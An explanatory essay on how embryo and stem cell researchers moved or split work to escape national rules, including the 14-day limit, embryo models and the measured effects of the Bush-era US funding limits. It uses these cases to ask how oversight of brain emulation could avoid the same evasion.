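# Regulatory arbitrage in embryo and stem cell research, and how brain emulation oversight could avoid it

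## Brain emulation, review gates and moving work to avoid rules

Brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces how a particular nervous system works, using measurements of that system. Researchers have so far worked mostly on worms and flies, though some, and at least one company, name the human brain as the eventual goal. A good enough copy of an animal or a person might be able to suffer, so several philosophers and organisations want some form of oversight before the technology matures. Any required review would probably start as the rule of one country, funder or university, but an emulation is mostly data, which crosses borders easily.

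Governments have regulated research on human embryos and embryonic stem cells piecemeal since the 1980s. Their rules differ, and scientists, clinics and companies have at times moved work, money or patients to places that allowed what they wanted to do. Lawyers and economists call this regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that a more lenient rule applies to it. The extent of arbitrage in embryo and stem cell research, and the routes people used, provide some of the closest evidence on whether people would avoid a brain emulation review in similar ways.

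### Scan, reconstruct, run

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) adopts the account of brain emulation given in *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014). In this account, researchers scan the structure of a particular brain in detail, build a software model faithful to the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. If it works, the running model has essentially the same internal causal structure as the original brain.

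*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the field's main technical survey, describes two kinds of measurement in the scan. Researchers first record from the living animal, with electrodes or with fluorescent indicators under a microscope. The second stage destroys the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections with an electron microscope. During reconstruction, software aligns the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. To run it, programmers give every neuron an equation, which may be as simple as "add up the inputs and fire at a threshold" or detailed enough to track individual ion channels. Many groups then connect the network to a simulated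 body.

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model of a brain an emulation only if it matches the original's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail. A model that matches the outputs by any other means is a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one.

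### What researchers had emulated by late 2026

The fruit fly's brain is the largest that anyone has simulated from a complete wiring diagram. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a full map of the male fly's central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. Google made it with the Janelia research campus in the United States. A comparable map of a female already existed. Both maps include the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, so a modeller can follow a signal from a sense organ to a muscle.

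Two preprints from the autumn of 2026 ran these maps inside simulated bodies. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned the female map into a network of 172,433 simple neurons and used it, without training, to steer a virtual fly toward smells. Across nine arenas the fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources. When the team shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, it reached 18 per cent. A month later, in *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran both the male and the female map, with more limited results. Sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend in every run, and in most tests a leg resisted being pushed. Neither network could stand up, walk on six legs or fly stably without added engineered controllers. When Muñoz Arias rebuilt the navigating fly, its success came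 from a hand-written steering rule to which the network supplied a single number. Minnick and colleagues do describe a fixed rule between network and legs, so the disagreement is about how much the wiring contributes to the behaviour.

Lifelike movement cannot settle that dispute. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three colleagues at the University of Washington used a trained artificial network to connect a worm's wiring to a fly's body, and the chimera walked like a real fly. They call the result biologically meaningless. A connectome also leaves out a great deal. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), Mineault lists the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron among the omissions, and states that "we have not uploaded flies". The wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, is well established. Yet a doctoral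 student in the field says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have not managed to emulate the worm's brain activity. Models of the worm do reproduce particular behaviours, but *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) warns against treating the most detailed of them as a copy of the whole nervous system.

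On the strict definition, nobody had convincingly emulated a whole animal by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the startup, Eon Systems, planned to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. No complete map of the mouse brain exists yet. The McGovern Institute estimates that one will take another 10 to 15 years, while Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* sees a path to one in about five and expects a running emulation of a human brain within decades. Anyone who wants a review in place before the first mouse emulation has between a few years and a couple of decades to design it.

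### Why some authors want review first

Sandberg considers the moral status of an emulated animal uncertain and thinks it may stay so. He therefore proposes a principle of analogy, that the treatment of a virtual animal should be judged as the same treatment of the animal it copies would be. He described this to Gizmodo as a precaution, saying it might be best to assume that an emulated system could have the same mental processes as its original. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his example of a mouse's tail. If pinching the real tail is cruel, the same cruel impulse is at work in pinching the simulated one. As worded, that argument does not depend on whether the emulation feels anything, although Sandberg's main concern is that it might.

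The principle spares a review board from having to solve the problem of consciousness. But a rule based on it also applies the local law on animals to emulations, which matters for relocation because that law differs between places. The European Union's directive on laboratory animals covers vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice bred for research, though federal funders set their own conditions. An emulated mouse would therefore have strong protection in the EU and patchier protection in the US, and an emulated fly would have almost none in either.

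Other authors ask for more than analogy. Chomanski reviews the work of philosophers who fear that researchers could unknowingly create suffering on an enormous scale, through engineering errors or because nobody can tell when a system has become conscious. Thomas Metzinger concludes that research aimed at artificial consciousness should stop, while John Basl would accept measures to reduce the risk. Chomanski adds a worry that would remain even if the suffering were under control. Anyone with access to the computer can erase, alter or secretly copy an emulation, which leaves it about as dependent on its makers as a small child, possibly for its entire existence. He thinks whether creating such a being is acceptable depends on which institutions protect it from the people in charge.

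There is a serious case that preparing to review brain emulations is premature or mistaken. Eric Mandelbaum, whose objections Chomanski summarises, argues that consciousness may depend on the particular chemistry of neurons, in which case a model at the level of whole cells would feel nothing however well it behaved. Mineault is confident that today's virtual flies are not conscious, and given how much their models leave out, he is very probably right. But the objection affects when a review should take effect much more than whether to prepare one. A researcher at the McGovern Institute points out that science has no agreed measure of consciousness, so a laboratory has no test for whether its model has become conscious. A workable rule would need a trigger that a reviewer can check, such as the species, the completeness of the map, or the connection of the model to a body with a sense of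 pain.

### Gates, and the absence of a binding one

A gate is a point in a research programme that researchers may pass only after review and approval. Each step of an emulation could have one. A gate before the scan would protect the animal or person whose brain is scanned. A gate before reconstruction would control who may hold a complete map of the brain. The welfare argument applies most directly to a gate before the emulation is run, because a stored connectome is inactive and, on nearly any view, feels nothing.

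Existing law is strongest at the start of brain emulation research, while the animal is alive. Most countries where this work happens already require a laboratory to get approval before it records from a living mouse and then kills it for its brain. Once the laboratory has turned that brain into a dataset, animal-research law barely applies, because it protects living animals.

No country, funder or regulator appears to have set a binding review gate specifically for brain emulation. Of the existing proposals, the closest to a code is the *Ethics Framework* from the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that works toward whole brain emulation. It outlines principles for safety review, transparency and accountability, and argues for creating oversight mechanisms before they are needed. The foundation can recommend a review, but it cannot stop a laboratory that declines one. It calls the framework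 a "living document" and invites public comment.

Chomanski goes further into institutional design and favours several competing overseers over a single central authority. He argues that a vulnerable being is safer when it does not depend on one party's discretion. That may be right about abuse by an overseer, but if the developer picks the overseer, competition may reward the lenient one. The record of embryo research gives reason to take this risk seriously.

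Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and their survey deliberately excludes ethics. In *Whole brain emulation*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says it thinks research on governing the technology could be important, and that it knew of nobody working full time on whether people should pursue it at all. With so few people in the field, a reviewer could know every serious group by name, but if two or three groups left, they would take a large share of the field with them.

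### Embryos as a candidate precedent

The human embryos that scientists study are mostly fertilised eggs a few days old, left over from fertility treatment. At about five or six days, an embryo contains cells that can become any cell type in the body. When a laboratory removes these cells and keeps them growing, they are called human embryonic stem cells. Making a new line of them, known as derivation, normally destroys the embryo. A line can multiply for years, and laboratories freeze samples and post them to colleagues abroad. The 14-day rule, which is a law in some countries and a guideline in others, prohibits growing human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984, choosing a point close to the first visible sign of the body's future axis.

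Embryo and stem cell research is a candidate precedent for brain emulation for three reasons. People disagree about what an embryo is owed, and no measurement will settle the disagreement. The research proceeds in stages (obtaining the embryo, growing it, deriving a line, distributing the line, using it), so a legislator can permit one stage and forbid another. Each country sets its own rules, and neighbouring countries have reached opposite answers. A stem cell line also resembles a connectome in that a single destructive act produces something other people can copy and use for years, even in places where the act itself might be illegal.

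In embryonic stem cell research, people object most to destroying the embryo, which happens once per line, at the beginning. In emulation, the possible harm comes at the end, from running the model, and anyone who holds the files can run it again. Regulators can enforce a rule on derivation by monitoring the limited number of laboratories that have embryos, but to enforce a rule on running they would have to track every copy.

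### Three ways around a rule, and three things that are not arbitrage

The simplest form of regulatory arbitrage is moving the activity elsewhere. Italy's 2004 law on assisted reproduction banned the use of donated eggs and sperm, so Italian couples went to clinics in Spain and elsewhere for them until the Constitutional Court struck down the ban in 2014. Choosing a country or state for its rules is also called jurisdiction shopping.

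Researchers can instead split a project so that each part takes place where it is allowed. In 2016 the fertility doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a boy who carried DNA from three people. His team had prepared the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother's womb in Mexico, because US rules in effect barred the procedure. An emulation project would be even easier to split, with the brain scanned in one country and the emulation run in another.

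A developer can also avoid a rule without crossing a border, by changing the product until it no longer fits the rule's definition. A law that defines an embryo as the product of fertilisation does not cover an embryo model, a structure grown from stem cells that imitates an embryo. Many scientists build such models for reasons unrelated to the law, so the same experiment can be either ordinary science or arbitrage, depending on why it is done. Some products are already near the edge of the definition of brain emulation. *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体*, a December 2026 article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Exin, a start-up in San Francisco, had connected an AI model to a living mouse for three nights and built a "digital twin" that predicts the animal's responses. The data come from one mouse and the work has not been peer reviewed. Exin had no rule to avoid, but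 a review gate that applied only to models built from a connectome would not cover such a twin.

Lawful collaboration and regulatory arbitrage can both spread research across the same countries. According to the McGovern Institute, hundreds of scientists and a worldwide community of proofreaders produced the first complete map of a fly's brain. They worked across borders because the job was enormous. Collaboration differs from arbitrage in that the work would have gone to the same place even if the rules had been the same everywhere. Arbitrage also differs from open law-breaking and concealment. Someone who grows an embryo past a legal limit in the country that set it is breaking the law, and the remedy is enforcement. Concealment hides the facts that would trigger a rule, for instance by giving an ethics committee a false description, and it calls for inspection. Arbitrage can take place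 openly with every permit in order, so stricter enforcement at home does little against it.

It is hard to tell whether a rule caused scientists to move, because they seldom put their reasons on record and usually have several. Salaries, colleagues and equipment also draw them abroad. A count of departures therefore overstates displacement, which is the activity that a rule moves elsewhere rather than stops or changes. The count also leaves out work that scientists never started, or that they redesigned and kept at home.

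## How embryo research rules differ between countries

Moving an experiment abroad gets a researcher around a rule only if the destination treats that experiment more leniently. *Modeling policy development* (Fabbri, Ginoza and colleagues, 2023) compares the rules of 11 countries with large research programmes, and *Mending the Gaps* (2022) covers stem cell policy in 46 European countries. Because both surveys cover only what the rules allow, they can show where scientists have an incentive to move but not whether anyone acted on it.

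### Five kinds of rule

Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990, which remains in force, makes it a crime to create an embryo for research or to use one for any purpose other than its own preservation. Germany is the only one of the 11 countries that forbids embryo research altogether, and Fabbri and colleagues class its penalties as harsh, along with those of France and Canada. German scientists may still work with imported stem cell lines if a central authority approves.

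In the United Kingdom, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 makes research on a human embryo a crime unless a specialist regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), has licensed the project. The laboratory must show that its work serves a purpose listed in the Act and requires embryos. A research ethics committee also reviews the project. A licence lasts at most three years, and the HFEA monitors the work while it runs. Oversight becomes much lighter once the laboratory produces a stem cell line. A steering committee for the UK Stem Cell Bank oversees established lines, and scientists can work on anonymised ones without an ethics review.

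The US Congress restricts federal funding for embryo research but leaves the research itself legal. Since 1996 it has attached the Dickey amendment to an annual spending bill. Kheriaty explains in *On Embryo-Destructive Research* that the amendment bars federal funding both for creating embryos for research and for research that destroys embryos. Kheriaty opposes such research, but his account of the amendment matches that of Fabbri and colleagues. A privately funded laboratory can do the research unless state law forbids it.

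China relies on guidelines, chiefly the ethical principles for embryonic stem cell research that two ministries issued in 2003. The ministries treat their guidelines as binding, but each institution's own ethics committee reviews the projects, and Fabbri and colleagues found no criminal penalties for specific laboratory techniques.

Some countries have had no specific rules. In 2022 Ireland had no stem cell legislation, and scientists could lawfully study embryos because the Supreme Court had settled the legal status of an embryo outside the body. *Mending the Gaps* attributes the long absence of legislation partly to the influence of the Catholic Church. In 2024 the Irish parliament passed an assisted reproduction act that covers embryo research.

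How scientists can avoid a rule depends on the kind of rule. An American scientist can avoid a funding condition by finding another funder, without having to move, while a German scientist who wants to work on embryos has to leave the country.

### Three experiments in five countries

The table shows how five countries treat three experiments: deriving a stem cell line from an embryo left over from fertility treatment, growing an embryo past day 14, and growing an embryo model from stem cells. Most of the entries come from the comparison by Fabbri and colleagues, with later changes added for the UK.

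| Country | Deriving a line from a surplus embryo | Growing an embryo past day 14 | Growing an embryo model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Licensed | Illegal, and no licence can permit it | Unaddressed in statute; voluntary code since 2024 |
| Germany | Illegal | Illegal | Unaddressed, unless the model could develop into a person |
| United States | Lawful under federal law but federally unfunded; states may forbid it | No federal ban; federally unfunded; professional guidelines set a limit | No federal ban; eligibility for federal funds unclear |
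| Australia | Licensed | Illegal | Licensed, if the model meets the legal definition of an embryo |
| China | Allowed after institutional review | Barred by ministry guidelines | Unaddressed; institutional review if the cells are embryonic |

A German scientist who wants to derive a stem cell line has much to gain by moving, because any of the other four countries offers a lawful route. Growing an embryo past day 14 is lawful in only one setting among the five countries, a privately funded laboratory in a US state without its own law, and most large US stem cell institutions have adopted National Academies guidelines that contain the same 14-day limit. The order of strictness changes for embryo models, where Australia is the strictest of the five despite being fairly permissive about real embryos.

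These differences can change quickly. Until November 2026 Dutch scientists could study only surplus embryos, which are already too old for research on the first hours after fertilisation. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reported that the Dutch Senate had voted by 38 to 35 to let laboratories create embryos for research, as the UK, Belgium, Sweden and Finland already do. Researchers may not implant these embryos or keep them beyond 14 days. Aleteia's *Les Pays-Bas autorisent la création d’embryons humains pour la recherche* (2026) reported that a central committee will decide whether each project is justified and proportionate. A Dutch laboratory that had considered doing such work in Belgium now has much less reason to.

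### The 14-day limit from 1984 to 2026

The Warnock committee tied the limit to the primitive streak, the band of cells that marks the body's future axis. After the streak appears, an embryo can normally no longer split into twins. Parliament put the limit into the 1990 Act, which requires a British laboratory to stop when the streak appears or 14 days after the process of creating the embryo began, whichever comes first. Time in storage does not count toward the 14 days.

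Warnock also wanted a limit that an inspector could check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her reasoning that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". Being easy to check probably helped the rule spread, since no treaty required other countries to adopt it. All ten countries in the comparison that allow embryo research have the 14-day limit in some form, though in the United States it exists only in professional guidelines. Countries differ on details such as whether time spent frozen counts (it doesn't in Australia, Canada and Spain) and whether work must stop if the primitive streak appears before day 14.

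The 14-day rule barely restricted scientists when nobody could keep an embryo alive for two weeks. Laboratories now can, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, reports that they destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it. Little is known about the weeks after day 14, which makes miscarriage and congenital disorders difficult to study. Supporters of a longer limit hope to learn more about both.

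Several bodies have since recommended change. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's main professional association, dropped the 14-day limit from its guidelines, as Williams reported in *Human Stem Cell Research Guidelines Updated*. The Health Council of the Netherlands later proposed 28 days, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*. In November 2024 the HFEA also recommended 28 days, according to *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* from the Progress Educational Trust (PET), a British charity that supports the extension. HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson acknowledged that some people reject all embryo research, while others accept the present rule but want scientists to do more with the first 14 days before asking for longer.

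No legislature in the comparison had extended the 14-day limit by the end of 2026. The Dutch parliament kept it in the law that relaxed the rules on creating embryos. In the UK, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics began a review in early 2025 and published two briefings that November, neither of which drew conclusions. In February 2026 it announced a summit with more than 100 participants (*Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’*). The Council's final report was due in the autumn, but in December its *Public dialogue* page still listed three possible futures for the rule without recommending any of them.

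France had no statutory time limit until 2021. A Senate version of that year's bioethics law would have allowed 21 days, but the National Assembly chose 14, in line with most other countries. This suggests that a widely shared limit can lead a country both to tighten its rules and to reject a looser limit. If the British Parliament adopts 28 days, foreign laboratories will have a new reason to send late-stage embryo work to Britain.

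### Embryo models and the edge of the definition

Whether an embryo model counts as an embryo depends on how a country defines "embryo". The Spanish definition refers to a fertilised egg, so it excludes structures assembled from stem cells. The German and Japanese definitions depend on whether the entity could become a human individual. The Australian definition combines potential, method of creation and stage of development. Legislators wrote most of these definitions before anyone could build a convincing model. Fabbri and colleagues searched the 11 countries' policies and found that most countries had not considered how to classify embryo models. France was the exception, and since 2021 its researchers have had to declare projects that use stem cells to model embryos or face possible criminal penalties.

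The gap was especially wide in Britain. The HFEA treats embryo models as different from embryos and outside its remit, and laboratory work on the stem cells involved does not need approval from a research ethics committee. A British team could therefore build a model without a licence and grow it with no statutory time limit. Not every model is made to avoid the law. Cambridge Reproduction's *Code of Practice* (2024) notes that laboratories can make models in large numbers and with identical genes, which helps in drug testing. But it also lists studying development beyond day 14 as a benefit, which is partly because the law forbids the same work on embryos. Fabbri and colleagues add that the threat of severe punishment gives researchers a reason to stress every difference between their models and embryos.

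Australian regulators closed the gap by applying their existing embryo law to embryo models. Scientists there had reprogrammed human skin cells into iBlastoids, which imitate an embryo of about five days. The regulators decided that iBlastoids met the statutory definition of an embryo, last revised in 2006, and therefore needed a licence from the national embryo research committee. The Nuffield Council contends that this decision "effectively halted" embryo model research in Australia. That claim needs some caution, because the Council gives no count of abandoned projects and makes the claim while urging Parliament to keep models out of the British embryo regime.

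The ISSCR has twice had to change its criterion for reviewing embryo models. Its 2016 guidelines required specialised review of any structure with "human organismal potential", meaning the capacity to develop into a person. Nobody could measure this, because the decisive test, placing the structure in a womb, would be unethical. In 2021 the society switched to whether a model was "integrated", which roughly means that it included the tissues that form the placenta as well as those of the embryo itself. Models without the full set of tissues then turned out to reach advanced stages too, and ISSCR's *Guidelines for Stem Cell Research and Clinical Translation* (2025) abandoned the distinction. Every three-dimensional model now needs appropriate review, a scientific rationale and a defined end point, and the society forbids using models to grow a baby outside the body.

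A brain emulation rule that applied only to conscious models would have the same defect as the 2016 guidelines. The 2025 approach covers the whole class of work and lets reviewers decide how much scrutiny each project needs. It subjects more harmless research to review, but developers cannot avoid it by leaving out one component.

Britain has moved toward a similar system, but one without legal force. The Cambridge code, which PET helped to write, asks researchers to submit each project to a national oversight committee. PET's *Regulating SCBEMs without reviewing standards akin to selling elastic by the metre* suggests that the code could become the rule in practice if major funders and research organisations adopt it. In 2025, according to PET's *Expanded oversight of embryo model research recommended*, the code's creators were still looking for money to implement it. The Nuffield Council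 wants Parliament to separate embryo models from embryos in law and to ban implanting the models. In mid-2026 it still described them as outside existing UK regulation. France may revisit its rules in its next bioethics law, which Willows (2026) discusses in *Embryo research and stem cells in France*.

The code does limit how far anyone can rely on the gap. If scientists came to believe that a model could very probably develop fully, it would count as an embryo and the 1990 Act would apply. A laboratory that improves its model is therefore more likely to come under the Act, although it may be hard to tell when the Act starts to apply.

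### Human cells in monkey embryos

The most often cited example of embryo research done abroad to avoid rules is an experiment in Kunming, in southern China. Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte, a Spanish biologist then at the Salk Institute in California, worked with a team led by the Chinese primate researcher Weizhi Ji. They injected 25 human stem cells into each of 132 macaque embryos and grew the embryos in dishes, never placing any in a womb. Three were still alive at day 19. The Spanish newspaper *El País* revealed the work in July 2019 and reported that the researchers had gone to China to avoid legal obstacles. The journal *Cell* published the results in April 2021.

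The rules at home, in the United States and Spain, were stricter, though less so than this suggests. The US National Institutes of Health refused to fund experiments that put human stem cells into early primate embryos, but no federal law prohibited them, so a privately funded team could have tried in California. Spain would have been more difficult. *Mending the Gaps* found that almost half of European countries have some prohibition on hybrids or chimeras, organisms that combine cells from two sources. Many of those laws either do not define a chimera or refer only to mixing human and animal reproductive cells, so it is unclear whether they cover experiments with stem cells.

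The researchers had reasons other than the rules to choose Kunming. It had a large macaque colony, and in 2019 Ji's group there had published a method for keeping monkey embryos alive in the laboratory for about 20 days. The work would quite possibly have gone to Kunming even if the rules had been the same everywhere. The legal motive reported by *El País* may have mattered, but it is weak evidence that the rules displaced the experiment.

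### Should countries have different rules?

The main defence of letting rules differ is moral pluralism, the view that people can reasonably disagree about embryo research and that each society may settle the question for itself. National embryo laws are often compromises reached after years of argument. In Spain, religious opposition failed to prevent more liberal laws, while in Italy the Catholic Church has remained a strong influence against them. A single global standard would override both outcomes. Fabbri and colleagues warn that something similar can happen without a treaty, because scientists whose national law doesn't cover their work may follow the guidelines of the ISSCR, a professional society. Voters in the countries concerned had no say in those guidelines.

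Differences between countries' rules also let governments learn from one another. Dutch legislators could study years of experience in Britain and Belgium before voting to allow the creation of research embryos. Regular reviews need not gradually undo a compromise, either. France and Israel both schedule reviews of their embryo laws, and Fabbri and colleagues found that neither country had removed its central prohibitions because of them.

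The objection is that an embryo's moral status, if it has one, does not change at the border, so a person who thinks destroying an embryo is a serious wrong has little reason to be satisfied that it happened in another country. Differences between countries' rules also favour laboratories with the money and contacts to work elsewhere. Some also fear that countries will compete to be lenient. European policy has become more liberal, and Denmark, Norway and Iceland have all replaced bans with regulation. But *Mending the Gaps* links such changes to pressure from interest groups, professional bodies and other countries, and does not document that governments acted because scientists had left. The 14-day rule's survival for more than three decades is also evidence against a general race to the bottom.

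Harmonising rules by treaty has limits, because the countries that join are those that already more or less agree. The 1997 Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on biomedicine, forbids creating embryos for research. Britain and Germany never joined it. The usual explanation is that Britain found it too strict and Germany found it too lax.

Whether differences between national rules are a problem depends largely on what the rules are for. Some citizens want their own universities and taxes kept out of work they consider wrong, and a national ban can achieve that even if the work continues abroad. A rule meant to protect the embryo fails if the experiment moves to another country. Most arguments for reviewing brain emulation concern the welfare of the emulated being, so differing national rules are harder to defend there. Countries may still disagree about whether an emulation can suffer, but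 a government that thinks it can does not protect the emulation by driving the project abroad.

### Does clear licensing keep research at home?

British institutions often cite their licensing system as a reason for the country's strength in embryo research. The Nuffield Council calls it world-leading and warns that the UK could lose its competitive edge if Parliament does not update the Act. Scientists plausibly prefer a demanding rule they understand to a vague one. The Babraham Institute's *Pioneering Code of Practice released for use of stem cell-based embryo models* (2024) states that the lack of explicit law on embryo models created uncertainty and held back research, even though almost everything was permitted.

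Australia also has a statute, a specialist committee and a clear power to license, and after the iBlastoid decision its researchers knew how the law applied to them. Yet the work stopped, if the Nuffield Council's account is right. A licence probably keeps a project in the country only when the team has a realistic chance of getting one in reasonable time. Strict limits may also discourage legal work. PET director Sarah Norcross argues that the 14-day rule deters researchers from projects that come near day 14, because permission and funding become harder to get. If she is right, some legal research is not done in any country.

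None of these organisations gives figures for how many embryo researchers stayed in Britain because of the licence, or left other countries for lack of one. Britain also has well-funded laboratories and a large fertility sector that supplies surplus embryos, and either could explain its success. The Dutch reform is a better test of whether clear permission keeps research in a country. If it does, there should be more Dutch projects on newly created embryos over the next few years, and Dutch scientists should do less of that work through partners in Belgium and Britain.

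## What the US limits on stem cell funding displaced

The United States provides the best-measured case of displacement in embryo research. From August 2001 to March 2009, the federal government funded experiments on some human embryonic stem cell lines but not others. The policy began on a known date and surprised many scientists. Their papers show where they worked and with whom, and several teams have used these records to estimate how much research the policy delayed, how much continued with other funding and how much moved abroad.

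### A condition on money, with a cut-off date

James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin derived the first human embryonic stem cell lines in 1998. The Dickey-Wicker amendment kept him from using federal money to destroy embryos, so he relied on money from Geron, a biotechnology company. Harriet Rabb, the chief lawyer at the Department of Health and Human Services, concluded that federal money could still pay for later experiments on the cells, because stem cells do not meet the definition of an embryo. Under that reading, which Kheriaty calls "creative", researchers could use private money to destroy the embryos and federal money for all the work that followed.

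The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, published guidelines on this basis in August 2000 and invited proposals. It had not awarded any of these grants when George W. Bush became president and put the proposals on hold. On 9 August 2001 he announced a compromise. According to *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012), federal grants could support research on lines that already existed that day, but not deriving new lines or studying them. Because the lines had to exist already, federal money could not reward anyone for destroying another embryo. More than sixty lines qualified at first, according to Kheriaty. Few were of much use for developing treatments, because laboratories had grown most of them on mouse cells that contaminated them.

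Like the amendment, the Bush policy restricted only federal money, so research funded by private, state or local money stayed legal under federal law. States could go further, and Louisiana banned all research that destroyed embryos. But Furman and colleagues observe that the restrictive states generally lacked strong embryonic stem cell research, so these bans had little to displace.

The cut-off date applied to lines from anywhere in the world. An Australian line, for example, could qualify only if it was derived before 9 August 2001. American scientists therefore could not get around the limit by ordering newer lines from abroad while keeping a federal grant. The cut-off was an early example of a provenance rule, which permits the use of a material only if its origin meets set conditions. It applied only to scientists who wanted federal money.

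### Separate laboratories and other people's money

A scientist who held a federal grant and also wanted to study newer lines needed a second laboratory, physically and organisationally separate from the first. Equipment bought with federal money had to stay out of the second laboratory. The arrangement was open and the policy expressly allowed it, but it was also a form of regulatory arbitrage that worked by splitting a project.

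The split was expensive to set up, and few universities could raise as much for a single field as Harvard did. Harvard founded its Stem Cell Institute in 2004, and several faculty members ran separate laboratories for embryonic work. By 2006 donors had given the institute about $50 million. In 2009 it distributed $15.6 million for research, some of it from a five-year, $25 million grant by the drug company GlaxoSmithKline.

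Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding for embryonic stem cell research roughly matched public funding in the years after 2001. The estimate is loose because it relies on public pledges and company spending. Federal funding was small enough for donors to match. The federal government spent about $550 million on stem cell research in 2005, but only about $24 million of that went to human embryonic cells.

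States later added much larger sums. In November 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised the state to borrow nearly $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years, but lawsuits held up the research grants until 2006. New Jersey became the first state to award research grants in December 2005, and Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts and New York also set up programmes. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) puts state support at $250 million in 2007. Furman and colleagues caution that states had awarded only a limited part of the approved money as research grants by that year.

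### Who reviewed work without federal money

Federal grants come with ethical conditions, which laboratories could often avoid by doing without the grants. The US had no national body like Britain's HFEA to license privately funded embryo research. Until 2005, universities and companies in states without laws on such research largely decided for themselves how much review the work needed.

That year the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published the guidelines that most large stem cell institutions later adopted. The Academies asked every institution to set up a committee of scientists, ethicists and members of the public to review embryonic stem cell research, whoever paid for it. California made this review a condition of its grants. Elsewhere the guidelines had no legal force, and a private company could ignore them.

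The federal government had the least influence over the derivation of new lines, the step it most objected to, because refusing to pay for that work meant giving up its usual means of setting terms for it. A funder of brain emulation research that simply refused to pay for running emulations would have the same problem if a developer could find money elsewhere.

### The shortfall of 2001 to 2003

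Furman and colleagues estimated what American scientists would have done without the policy by comparing embryonic stem cell research with RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that the policy did not restrict. The two fields were comparable because American laboratories had pioneered both in 1998, biologists regarded both as major advances, and a laboratory could not easily switch from one to the other.

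The team began with 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells, from a list NIH published in June 2001, and 51 founding papers on RNA interference. For each year up to 2007, they counted how often later papers cited each group, separating citations by American and foreign authors. Scientists generally cite the work they build on, so a citation is a rough sign of follow-up research.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time in two groups. Suppose American and foreign scientists each cited the stem cell papers 100 times a year before 2001, and afterwards the Americans cited them 90 times a year and the foreigners 150 times. The American total has fallen to 60 per cent of the foreign one. If it fell by the same proportion in RNA interference, the likely cause is the general growth of science abroad, and the estimated effect of the policy is zero. If the American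 and foreign totals in RNA interference stayed equal, the estimate is a shortfall of 40 per cent.

Furman and colleagues put the actual American shortfall at 35 to 40 per cent overall, most of it in the first three years. They estimate that American output was about 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001, 59 per cent below in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 they could no longer distinguish the shortfall from zero.

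None of these figures measures the share of research that moved abroad. In the invented example, American citations fell by only a tenth, and growth abroad accounts for the rest of the gap. A project that moves from Boston to Singapore widens the gap twice, because it lowers the American total and raises the foreign one. The ratio also changes in much the same way whether an American scientist abandons a project or a foreign scientist independently starts one.

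The August policy probably did not cause the whole shortfall either. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so most papers published in 2001 must have been under way before Bush spoke. They attribute that year's drop to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election. This is plausible, since NIH had stopped considering grant proposals, but scientists would have had little time to react.

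The finding also depends on the comparison field. When the team used research on adult and animal stem cells as the comparison instead of RNA interference, a distinct American decline appeared only in 2002 and 2003. The team considers this a poor comparison because scientists blocked from embryonic work could have switched to other stem cells. But switching would have increased American work on those cells and widened the gap. The smaller gap fits better with a broader slowdown in American stem cell research. The policy may have contributed to this slowdown too, since many laboratories worked with several kinds of stem cell.

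The team found a shortfall in 2002 and 2003 in every comparison it made, so this is the best-supported part of the result. The policy very probably held American scientists back for at least two years.

### Recovery at rich universities and with foreign partners

Across the whole period, output fell by about 33 per cent at the 25 leading American research universities and by about 46 per cent at other American institutions. The leading universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 and then caught up almost completely, while the others had only partly recovered by 2007. Interviews by the research team suggest that the gap arose because the policy constrained scientists who depended on federal grants much more than those whose universities could turn to donors.

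Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell less than papers by Americans alone. Joint papers dropped in 2001, but the policy had no apparent effect on them after that. Furman and colleagues suggest that some Americans, possibly those at poorer institutions, found partners in countries with easier access to new cell lines. The foreign partner could derive the cells or run the restricted experiments while the American laboratory did complementary work, so Americans could take part without emigrating or building a second laboratory.

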